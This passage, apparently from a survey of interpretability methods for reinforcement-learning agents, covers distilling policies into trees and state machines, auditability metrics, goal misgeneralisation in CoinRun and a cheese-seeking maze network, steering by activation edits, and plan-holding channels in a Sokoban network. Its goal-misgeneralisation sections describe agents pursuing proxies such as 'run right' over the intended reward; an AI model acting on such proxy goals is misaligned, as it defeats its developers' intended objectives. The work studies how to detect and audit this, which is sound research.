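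Fidelity, or agreement on actions, is a better check than the score, but it depends on which states the auditor uses. In ordinary play, a tree that follows the ball could agree closely with a network that follows the opponent's paddle. To distinguish them, the auditor would need states in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are far apart.

An overall percentage can also hide a rare action that the copy never gets right. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the match separately for each action. They define a vocabulary of facts about the environment, and a program searches for logical rules in that vocabulary that account for the agent's recorded behaviour. Their "activation rate" measures how well the rules for an action match what the agent does. A low rate could mean that the agent behaves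 inconsistently or that the vocabulary lacks the fact the agent responds to, and these two cases need different follow-up tests.

### State machines from networks with memory

A plain tree maps the game's current state to an action, so it can't represent a policy whose actions depend on what happened earlier. Recurrent networks have a memory, a list of numbers that they update at every step. Koul, Fern and Greydanus turned such networks into Moore machines in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018). A Moore machine has a finite number of states, which here represent the policy's memory rather than the game. Each state has a fixed action, and a table gives the next state for every combination of current state and observation.

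The method has three stages:

1. Quantise the memory and the observations. The researchers train two small networks, one for each, that compress their input into a code and then reconstruct it. Every number in the code must be −1, 0 or 1. They insert these into the original network, so that all information about the past and the present has to pass through the codes. If the score drops, they train the altered network further to match the original's action probabilities.
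2. Tabulate the transitions. They let the altered network play and record which memory code follows each combination of memory code and observation code. A code with 64 positions has 3⁶⁴ possible values, but only a few hundred or a few thousand occur in play.
3. Minimise the machine. A standard algorithm merges states for as long as the smaller machine still gives the same actions on the recorded transitions.

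They first tried this on artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. In one family of tasks, the method recovered it in 11 of 12 runs. They then extracted machines from networks that played six Atari games, using four code sizes for each:

| Game | States before minimising | States after | Network's score | Machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 21 | 21 |
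| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

Some of these machines are easy to interpret. The Freeway policy always moves up. The Bowling policy performs a fixed sequence of actions and then repeats a loop, whatever is on the screen. This pattern is hard to notice by watching the policy play. In the three-state Pong machine, the observation alone determines the next action, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy does not need memory.

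In Breakout, by contrast, the machine scored just over half as much as the network. After clearing the first wall, the player has to press a button to continue. The network presses it but the machine doesn't, so the game times out. This moment is rare, so it had little influence on how the codes were trained. Any copy fitted to ordinary play could fail in the same way at rare moments, which are often the ones an audit needs to check.

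#### What minimising hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, made little further progress in interpreting the small machines. The game images that led into a single state showed quite different situations. The algorithm merges states when this preserves the machine's behaviour, without any information about what the states mean.

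Gaps in the table make such mergers easier. Suppose one state occurs just after a serve and another in the middle of a rally. Both output "up", and no observation follows both in the recorded games. Their table entries don't conflict, so the algorithm can merge them. The result is correct for the recorded games, but the merged state no longer corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the full machine and made simpler changes, such as replacing a chain of states that has no branches with a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, where the next step depends on the observation. One Pong machine with almost 400 states had a single decision point, which it reached once per round and left through one of three loops. The images that led into different loops were nearly identical. The machine branched on a very slight difference in the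 ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

The distinction did not look useful, so the researchers removed all but one of the branches. The machine then played a fixed sequence without responding to the screen, and it still scored 21. They repeated the procedure for six other Atari games and could remove all the decision points in each without losing any score.

These results need not contradict the earlier finding that a Pong policy uses only the current observation. All the games were deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same images at the same moments. No amount of recorded play can therefore distinguish a policy that responds to each image from one that replays a memorised sequence of actions. The pruning shows that these games can be won without using the screen, but not that the original networks ignored it, since most of the machines branched on it before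 pruning.

An auditor could separate the two by adding some randomness to the game, but the method works less well on randomised games. On cart-pole with random starting positions, it gave a clear machine with two decision points, which pushes left until the pole's velocity crosses a threshold and then pushes right. But on Lunar Lander, one machine had 1,426 states and 195 decision points, and pruning removed only 11 of them. In randomised Atari games, different runs passed through mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether the method was failing or the networks had memorised many separate sequences.

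### Comparing agents by their rules

An auditor may also want to know whether several agents trained in the same way have learned the same thing. One possible check is to extract rules from each agent and count how many they share. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested this on eight cart-pole agents and eight agents for Acrobot, a task in which a two-part arm must swing itself upwards. The study is a single-author September 2026 preprint on toy tasks, so its numbers should not be assumed to hold for larger systems.

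Liu divided the range of each input into four bins. Cart-pole has four inputs, which gives 4⁴ = 256 cells, and all eight agents shared the same cells. Each rule has the form "in this cell, take this action". Liu added a rule to an agent's list if the agent had taken that action there at least eight times during training and in at least 70% of its visits to the cell. The overlap of two lists is the number of rules they share divided by the number that appear in either.

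The average overlap between cart-pole agents was 0.56. For one pair with an overlap of 0.58, Liu also compared the agents' actions on 10,000 new states, half from each agent's own play. The two lists had 77 cells in common and agreed on all of them, but the agents themselves chose the same action in only 51.4% of the states, close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between cart-pole's two actions.

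The gap has several possible causes, and the study does not establish how much each contributed. A cell contains many states, so two agents can follow the same rule on average while differing in most of the individual states. Liu also found that in the states one agent visited, the other chose a single action almost every time. On average, an agent's list of rules covered only 48% of the steps in test games, and where a rule applied, it matched the agent's action 89% of the time. Finally, the rules came from training, when agents choose partly at random, while the comparison used each finished agent's preferred action.

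Liu's broader argument is that "auditable" covers six properties, which need separate tests:

| Property | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Is the log an unaltered record of the run? | passed on both tasks |
| Lossless coding | Does the compressed log restore exactly? | passed on both tasks |
| Rule coverage | How often does some rule apply to a new state? | 48% of steps for an average cart-pole agent |
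| Behavioural agreement | Do two agents act alike on fresh states? | 51.4% for one cart-pole pair |
| Composition quality | How well does a policy built from all eight lists play? | 206 on cart-pole, where single agents average 331 |
| Value-model reliability | Are fitted estimates of future return good enough to use? | failed on both tasks |

The first two results show why a single overall grade would be misleading. Liu's checks can detect a changed number in a log of more than a million steps, but any policy, even a bad one, can produce a flawless log. The quality of a combined policy also depended on how Liu collected the rules. On Acrobot, the combined policy scored −443 with rules from training and −142 with rules based on the agents' preferred actions. The Acrobot agents were poor subjects in any case, because all eight scored −500, the lowest possible result, when they used their preferred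 actions. Their rule lists overlapped by only 0.096 on average, and Liu did not measure their agreement on new states.

Liu also trained cart-pole agents with rules extracted from their own networks, letting each rule override the network's choice wherever it applied. After training, one network scored 486 out of 500 alone and 96 with its rules. Another scored 218 alone and 500 with its rules. In both cases, the rules were clearly a different policy from the network they came from.

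### Size and readability

Even a perfectly faithful copy may be hard to understand as a whole. The 769-node Pong tree has 385 leaves. If the tree were balanced, a person could trace any one decision by answering eight or nine questions, but describing the policy in general would mean examining all 385 leaves to find what they have in common. The half-cheetah tree has almost 4,900 leaves, too many for anyone to keep in mind, even though every rule is explicit. Zachary Lipton has argued that a compact neural network can be easier to understand than a deep tree.

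Lipton's argument depends on whether the reader wants to work out one action or read the whole policy. A tree is much better suited to the first task because each decision uses only one path. Kohler and colleagues measured the effort of both tasks without human readers. They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate larger networks. The policies were ordinary trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, linear formulas and small neural networks. To evaluate them, they rewrote policies as plain Python programs with every operation written out in sequence. They used the time a program takes to choose an action to approximate the effort of working out one decision, and its size in bytes to approximate the effort of reading the whole policy.

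Trees were faster than neural networks, as expected, but some neural networks did better than trees with a similar number of parameters, which supports Lipton's objection. The best compromise between score and simplicity was a small neural network for Lunar Lander and a tree for Pong.

These measurements are easy to make and repeat, but they are a rough guide to what people understand. Kohler and colleagues support them by noting that earlier user studies reached similar conclusions, but those studies were mostly about classifiers, not agents that act over time. A byte count also doesn't measure meaning. A question about the ball's height can take up as much space as one about an unnamed internal number, even though a reader can make sense of only the first.

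Small programs can also play poorly. In Seaquest, a submarine game that the researchers represented with 180 numbers, none of the distilled policies reached the target score of 2,000. A rule list for such games can stay short if its rules choose among skills instead of single actions, but an auditor then has to find out what each skill does.

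## A maze solver with two goals

Researchers can also look for the activations that a network's choices depend on, without replacing the network with a readable copy. One detailed study examined a network that moves a mouse through mazes. During training, the mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese, which was always in the top right of the maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes continues towards the top right. By changing a single activation, researchers could often send the mouse to a place they chose. It is less clear whether they had found the network's goals.

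Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2022. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then studied its internals in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Alex Turner, who supervised that study, had published early results as TurnTrout in the post series *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (2023).

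### An agent that runs past the coin

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent but pursues the wrong goal, from capability failure, where it no longer does anything sensible. Goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. These conditions do not guarantee that the agent will learn the proxy.

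Their best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

A raw success rate can hide this, because the coin is often in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a trained agent collected 59.13% of randomly placed coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava, and the trained agent kept moving to the right after missing a coin.

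"Run to the end" could still mean that the agent is moving right or that it is heading for the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by making the wall permeable. The agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" is the better description.

The training algorithm, PPO, also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. An auditor who inferred the policy's goal from the critic would therefore have been wrong.

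Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

### Cheese in the top right

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, placing the cheese at random within the top-right n × n squares of the maze for network n. As the region grew, the mouse went more reliably to cheese in other parts of the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) reuses the set-up with regions of size 1 to 10 and describes the same trend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also included a rebuilt version of this maze among those in which they measured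 how rare distinguishing levels can be.

Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5. It has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters, and it learned from 100,000 mazes over 200 million steps. At each step it receives a small colour image of the whole maze and chooses whether to stay put or move up, down, left or right. It has no memory of earlier steps.

With n = 1, a mouse earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach the cheese or to go to the top-right corner. With n = 5, the rewards differ slightly because a mouse that has reached the region may still be several steps from the cheese, so it was somewhat useful in training to respond to the cheese. The networks trained with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region, while those trained with larger regions sometimes did.

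### Predicting which way the mouse turns

The mouse starts in the bottom left, and the mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads to any square. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner overlap at first, then split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square.

They ran the network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They dropped mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese in the region where it was placed during training, which left 5,239. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

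To improve on that guess, the researchers used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a maze by a fitted coefficient, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. They fitted it on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the rest. They tried 11 features one at a time, and six gave better predictions than the constant guess. All six were distances from the cheese to something else, and the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were longer.

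Many of these distances rise and fall together, which makes individual coefficients unreliable. With all six in one model, accuracy was 84.1%, but some coefficients changed sign. Mini and colleagues kept the three features whose signs stayed stable across 2,000 random splits of the data. These gave an accuracy of 82.4%. The researchers then fitted the same three features to 13 networks, with n from 3 to 15:

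| Distance | Accuracy if left out | Coefficient across 13 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | 75.9% | negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 81.9% | negative in all 13 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 81.7% | negative in 9, zero in 3, positive in 1 |

The model makes a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. This shows that the choice depends on the maze, but the model still gets about one outcome in six wrong. It predicts only whether the mouse reaches the cheese. A mouse that misses the cheese may not reach the corner either, and in some mazes it settles in a dead end well below the corner.

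Regression cannot show that a distance causes the choice, but Mini and colleagues have more direct evidence for the number of steps from an edited maze. They lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping both straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese. They are less sure about the straight-line distance from the decision square, and the mixed coefficients in the other networks support their caution.

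### Channels that track the cheese

The network has a layer with 128 channels about halfway through. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid over the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and looked at how the channels changed. In channel 55, a patch of positive values followed the cheese. They found 11 channels by eye that did something similar.

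A channel can follow the cheese without affecting the mouse, so the researchers tested the channels by resampling. They ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations in the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's position, the replacement should not change the mouse's behaviour when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the cheese is in different places, the mouse should act as if it had moved to its position in the other maze.

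Across 200 mazes, replacements with the cheese in a different place changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels influence the choice, largely through the cheese's position, but some other information about the maze also has an effect.

A second measurement was less clear. The researchers averaged the change in action probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes and added a control with 11 other channels chosen at random:

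| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels have a larger effect when the cheese moves than when it stays in the same place. But they also have a larger effect than the other channels when it stays in the same place, where the hypothesis predicts no effect. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely right. They suggest they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on behaviour. An average over all squares could also hide large changes at the few squares where the cheese matters.

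### Sending the mouse elsewhere

If channel 55 marks the cheese, a false mark should attract the mouse. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to +5.5 at a chosen square's position and changed nothing else in the network. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. In other cases it ignored the false mark, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

They did not measure success by counting arrivals. For each target, they took the direct route from the start and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along it:

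score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

The score is a typical probability per step, so it can be high even when the mouse is unlikely to walk to the target without a wrong step. If the probability is 0.9 at each of ten steps, the score is 0.9, but the mouse walks directly to the target only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. It may still arrive more often than that, since it can take a wrong step and come back.

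In 13 × 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the score averaged 0.647 over all targets when the researchers edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they made a smaller edit in all 11 channels. These averages include targets that the mouse tends to approach anyway, so the change in score with distance from the route to the top-right corner is more informative. When they edited seven of the channels, the score fell from about 0.9 for targets on that route to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away, then levelled off at around 0.2. The edit did better than no edit at every distance.

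Scores were also lower in larger mazes. Turner had earlier thought the opposite, that the mouse was harder to redirect in small mazes, but that impression came from individual examples, which are evidently a poor guide to the average.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that parts of the network they did not find also track the cheese, so an auditor who disabled the 11 channels could not assume that the cheese had stopped influencing the agent.

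### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers also steered the network without choosing particular channels. They ran it on two images of a maze that differed only in whether the cheese was present, with the mouse at the start in both. They called the difference between the two sets of activations the cheese vector, and subtracted it from the network's activations at every later step in that maze.

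Suppose, for illustration, that the layer had only three activations:

| | Activations |
|---|---|
| At the start, with cheese | (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) |
| At the start, without cheese | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) |
| Cheese vector | (0.8, 0.0, 0.1) |
| Later in the maze, with cheese | (0.7, 0.6, 0.5) |
| Later in the maze, after subtraction | (−0.1, 0.6, 0.4) |

At the mouse's starting position, subtracting the difference restores the activations of the maze without cheese. Once the mouse moves, the activations change, so the subtraction is not guaranteed to do this. The experiment tests whether the same difference still works elsewhere in the maze.

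Across 100 mazes, the procedure reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. Turner repeated it on the other pretrained networks and found that it worked on all those that clearly detoured towards cheese.

Three further results suggest that subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from detecting cheese at a particular place, rather than removing its general tendency to seek cheese. Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to seek the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image.

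Turner made a second vector, for the top right corner, by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the top right, often in other mazes too. However, a vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the centre of a larger one. Subtracting the vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and Turner could not explain why. Applying both vectors together could make the mouse ignore the cheese and head more firmly for the corner.

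Adding a multiple of a vector moves the activations along a straight line. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, notes that this works when the network represents the concept along a straight line, which it may not do. That is one possible reason a vector may work in one direction and fail in the other, but the maze experiments do not test it.

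### Goals or habits

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals". The interventions support part of this conclusion. The network represents the cheese's position in several channels, and its moves depend on those channels. It also responds to the top right, and researchers can strengthen that response separately.

But a channel that marks where the cheese is may be part of the network's perception rather than its goals. The two are also hard to tell apart in other cases. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes a Minecraft agent that attacked a villager standing under tree leaves, apparently because it mistook the villager for part of a tree. The paper classes this as goal misgeneralisation, though one could equally call it a failure to recognise a villager.

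Alternatively, the maze network may have a set of habits, each triggered by the mouse's surroundings. The mouse might turn towards nearby cheese and otherwise keep going up and to the right wherever the walls allow. These habits would have to be flexible, since the mouse finds its way through new mazes and so can't be replaying a memorised route.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation includes a test for goal-directed behaviour. The test compares how probable a path is if the policy is optimising some reward function with how probable it is under a fixed policy that optimises nothing. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that always went to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere. The test distinguishes competence from confusion, but it doesn't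 obviously separate a goal from a flexible habit. The result depends on which reward functions and fixed policies the auditor considers and on their prior probabilities. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

A more specific approach is to write down what two fixed goals would predict. Suppose the cheese is worth C and the corner K, and they are a and b steps away. With a discount factor γ, the mouse should choose the cheese when

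Cγᵃ > Kγᵇ

For fixed C and K, only the difference a − b matters, so a more distant corner should make the cheese more attractive. But Mini and colleagues tried four measures of the distance from the decision square to the top right, and none predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese". The best predictor was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, which is not in the formula. This counts against the simplest version of the two-goal account, but doesn't rule out a more complicated one in which the value of the cheese depends on where it lies. A feature that doesn't predict the outcome on its own may also still matter in combination with others.

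The formula also suggests a test that needs no access to the network's internals. Each step from the decision square towards the cheese reduces a by one and increases b by one, so a mouse with two fixed goals should never have a reason to turn back. A mouse with habits might turn back if its surroundings trigger a different habit on the way. Auditors could place the mouse at every square along the corridor and compare the action probabilities. They could also add loops to the maze to create two routes to the cheese, then block the shorter one and see whether the mouse takes the longer one. Inside the network, the strongest evidence for goals would be a component that compares the two destinations, or channels that hold a whole plan, like those researchers later reported in a network that plays Sokoban.

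Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, directly tested how consistently maze agents choose between objects. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some in a single stage and some in two stages with different targets. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects and 100 runs per pair.

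If an agent's choices are consistent, a single score for each object should be enough to predict them. Brown and Young assumed that the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs, although training had not required the agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects.

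After the second stage of training, the agents also still pursued features of the first target to some extent, even when the second target lacked them. An auditor who knew only the latest training objective would therefore have missed part of what the agents pursued.

These results make it more reasonable to describe maze agents as having stable preferences. But a habit of approaching anything shaped like a cross would also produce consistent scores. Brown and Young combined the outcomes for each pair across many mazes, so their scores do not show whether an agent's preference changes with distance or layout, as the cheese seeker's appears to.

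## A Sokoban player whose plans can be read

Mini and colleagues found where the maze network represents the cheese, but not a planned route to it. Researchers have since found planned routes in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They can use its activations to predict where it will push each box, often many moves ahead, and can edit them to make it choose another route. They have also used its weights to work out much of how it chooses a route.

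### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and has to push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 playing area. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

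Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced the network's design in 2019 and called it DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It has three layers with 32 channels each, laid over the board like the channels of the maze network. Before every move, the network runs through the three layers three times. Each pass starts from the activations of the previous pass, and these carry over from one move to the next, so the network has a memory. A final block of ordinary layers turns the result into a move. The network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) has 1.29 million parameters, about 0.8 million of them in that final block.

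The training was model-free, meaning that the network received no simulator of the game or procedure for searching through possible moves. MuZero, by contrast, learns an explicit model of its environment and searches it before choosing a move. DRC networks nevertheless play Sokoban better than MuZero, according to a 2024 study by Chung, Niekum and Krueger that Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) cite in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

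### Extra passes before the first move

One sign of planning is that the network plays better when it has more time. Researchers can hold the agent still at the start of a level and show the network the opening position again, which adds three passes for every step of waiting. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give the solve rates with and without six waiting steps:

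| Levels | No waiting | Six waiting steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |

The gain on medium levels is 4.7 percentage points. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) describes a level that the agent makes unsolvable if it has to move at once, but solves if it has to wait first. On another level, the agent walks back and forth before it starts on the puzzle, although it loses points for every step. When it has to wait at the start, it takes a more direct route.

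None of this proves that the network plans. Information needs several passes to cross the board, so a network that only followed rules of thumb might also play better once the activations near a box had time to reflect a distant wall. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* concluded that the network probably runs a search, but could not exclude rules of thumb that span several moves.

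### Probing for future moves

Bush and colleagues call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained their own DRC network for 250 million steps and looked for evidence of each behavior.

They first defined two labels for every square of the board. One records the direction of the agent's next step onto the square, and the other records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on what the agent does for the rest of the level, so nobody can fill them in just by looking at the board.

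For each layer, the researchers trained linear probes to predict a square's labels from the 32 activations at that square. They trained the probes on recordings of 3,000 levels and tested them on another 1,000. Each probe had only 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five possible answers, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle by itself. As a control, they trained other probes on the picture of the board instead of the activations.

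Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always predicting it. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which is the average of the separate F1 scores for the five labels. The probes on the network's activations scored far higher than the controls in all three layers. Adding the activations of the eight neighbouring squares barely improved the scores, which suggests that the network represents each label at the square it refers to.

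### Watching a plan form

The predicted labels for all squares form a map of arrows, which Bush and colleagues treat as the network's plan. The arrows mostly join into continuous routes from boxes to targets. The researchers read the map after every pass and saw the routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time, until they met.

Some plans also changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one example, a longer route replaced a short one that the agent could not have used, because taking it would have blocked the agent's way to the other side of the box. In other examples, two boxes had routes to the same target until one switched to a different target.

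The researchers chose these examples from boards they had designed, and it's easy to read reasoning into a changing set of arrows. The plans also didn't always change when they should have. When the researchers removed a wall mid-level to open a shortcut, the network switched to it on some boards and ignored it on others.

Two measurements were more systematic. In the first, across 1,000 levels with five waiting steps, the plan predicted the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over the 15 extra passes. The second used levels with a trap. One target lies at the entrance to a corridor, with a box beside it, and a second box and target lie at the far end. The obvious first move is to push the nearer box onto the nearer target, but this permanently blocks the corridor.

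If the network searches backwards from the far end, it should need more time for longer corridors. It needed no waiting steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor was 2 squares long, one step for 6 squares, two for 10 and three for 14. This pattern fits a backward search well, although any signal that spread slowly from the far end would also produce it.

### Changing the plan

The probes can also be used to edit the plan. Each answer has its own list of 32 weights, and adding the list for "never" to the activations at a square makes the network more likely to represent that square as unused. Bush and colleagues built 25 levels where the agent can take a short or a long route, and 25 where a box can. They rotated and mirrored these levels to get 200 of each kind.

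Without edits, the agent always used the short route. The researchers added "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe edit | Agent's route: random edit | Box's route: probe edit | Box's route: random edit |
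|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits, used as a control, often succeeded too, probably by disrupting the short route, but the probe edits did at least 24 points better in every case. After four steps, the probes also showed a plan that followed the long route, most of which the researchers had not edited.

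An edit that made the short route look like a wall would have had the same effect, so these results alone do not show whether the edits changed the agent's plan or its perception of the board. Another experiment avoids this problem by using only arrows. Bush and colleagues took 200 corridor levels that the agent never solved without waiting. They added an arrow for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the nearer box out of the way, and the agent could then solve levels it had always failed. The effect depended on the layer; in the second layer, for example, the arrow for the box did no better than a random edit.

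### Channels that hold the plan

A probe combines many activations, including some that may only be correlated with the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan from single channels instead. They studied another DRC network, trained for 2 billion steps, and inspected all 96 channels by eye.

| Group | Channels | What an active square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box path | 20 | The agent will push a box from this square in the channel's direction |
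| Agent path | 10 | The agent will move from this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels. Some path channels cover about the next ten steps, and others cover moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two different pushes for one square. Suppose one box has to be pushed right across a square, and another has to be pushed down across it later. The downward push stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then moves to a short-term channel.

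The agent's path depends on the paths of the boxes. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, so the weights copy each "down" value from a box channel to an agent channel one square higher. The next-action channels extract the direction at the agent's current square, and the final block turns this into a move.

### How the weights build a path

The layers are convolutional, which means that each applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every position on the board. These kernels measure 3 × 3, so in one layer a square can affect only its immediate neighbours. Once Taufeeque and colleagues knew what the channels meant, they could interpret the kernels between them. They describe four mechanisms:

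1. **Starting paths.** Some kernels respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and place the first values of a path beside them.
2. **Extending paths.** Plan-extension kernels copy a value to the next square in the channel's direction, which extends a path forwards from a box. Others copy it to the previous square, which extends a path backwards from a target. Weaker kernels pass values between directions so that a path can turn.
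3. **Pruning.** When a path runs into a wall, the network produces a negative value there. The plan-extension kernels carry this value back along the path and cancel it.
4. **Competition.** Short-term channels for different directions subtract from one another at the same square, so the strongest direction suppresses the others.

#### One board, pass by pass

The following example applies these rules to a small board. The values are invented, and each pass moves a value by exactly one square.

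| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| a (box) | b | c |
| d | wall | e |
| wall | wall | f (target) |

Free squares above the top row and to the left of the box let the agent get behind it. The solution is to push the box right twice and then down twice. If the agent pushes the box down to d, the box is stuck in a corner and the level is lost.

At the start, the network marks both "right" and "down" at a, because the box could go either way. It also marks "down" at e, since a push from there reaches the target.

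| Passes | "Right" at a | "Down" at a | "Down" at d | "Down" at the wall below d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the first pass, the rightward path grows from a to b, while the path from the target grows back from e to c. The two paths join into a complete route and stop growing. The downward path grows to d in the same pass and runs into the wall in the second, which produces a value of −1. The −1 moves back to d in the third pass and cancels the 1 there, then does the same at a in the fourth. Only "right" remains at the box's square, so the agent pushes the box right.

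After three passes, when the agent would normally have to move, the two directions are still tied. One waiting step adds three more passes, which is enough to break the tie and prevent a push that would make the level unsolvable. The real network is faster because a value can travel through several layers in each pass, but it can still run out of time on larger or more complicated boards.

When both routes lead to the target, pruning cannot determine which one the network takes. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the network's computation on such a board, where "down" and "right" started with similar values at the box's square. "Down" won during the second step because the weights reinforce it slightly more than "right".

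### Testing the explanation

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these mechanisms by disabling them. When they set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, as the competition account predicts. To test pruning, they changed negative values at walls to positive ones, and on one board the network then planned a route through a wall.

They repeated the pruning test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which a planned path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making that value positive preserved the path in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers suggest that negative values in short-term channels also have other functions, such as competition.

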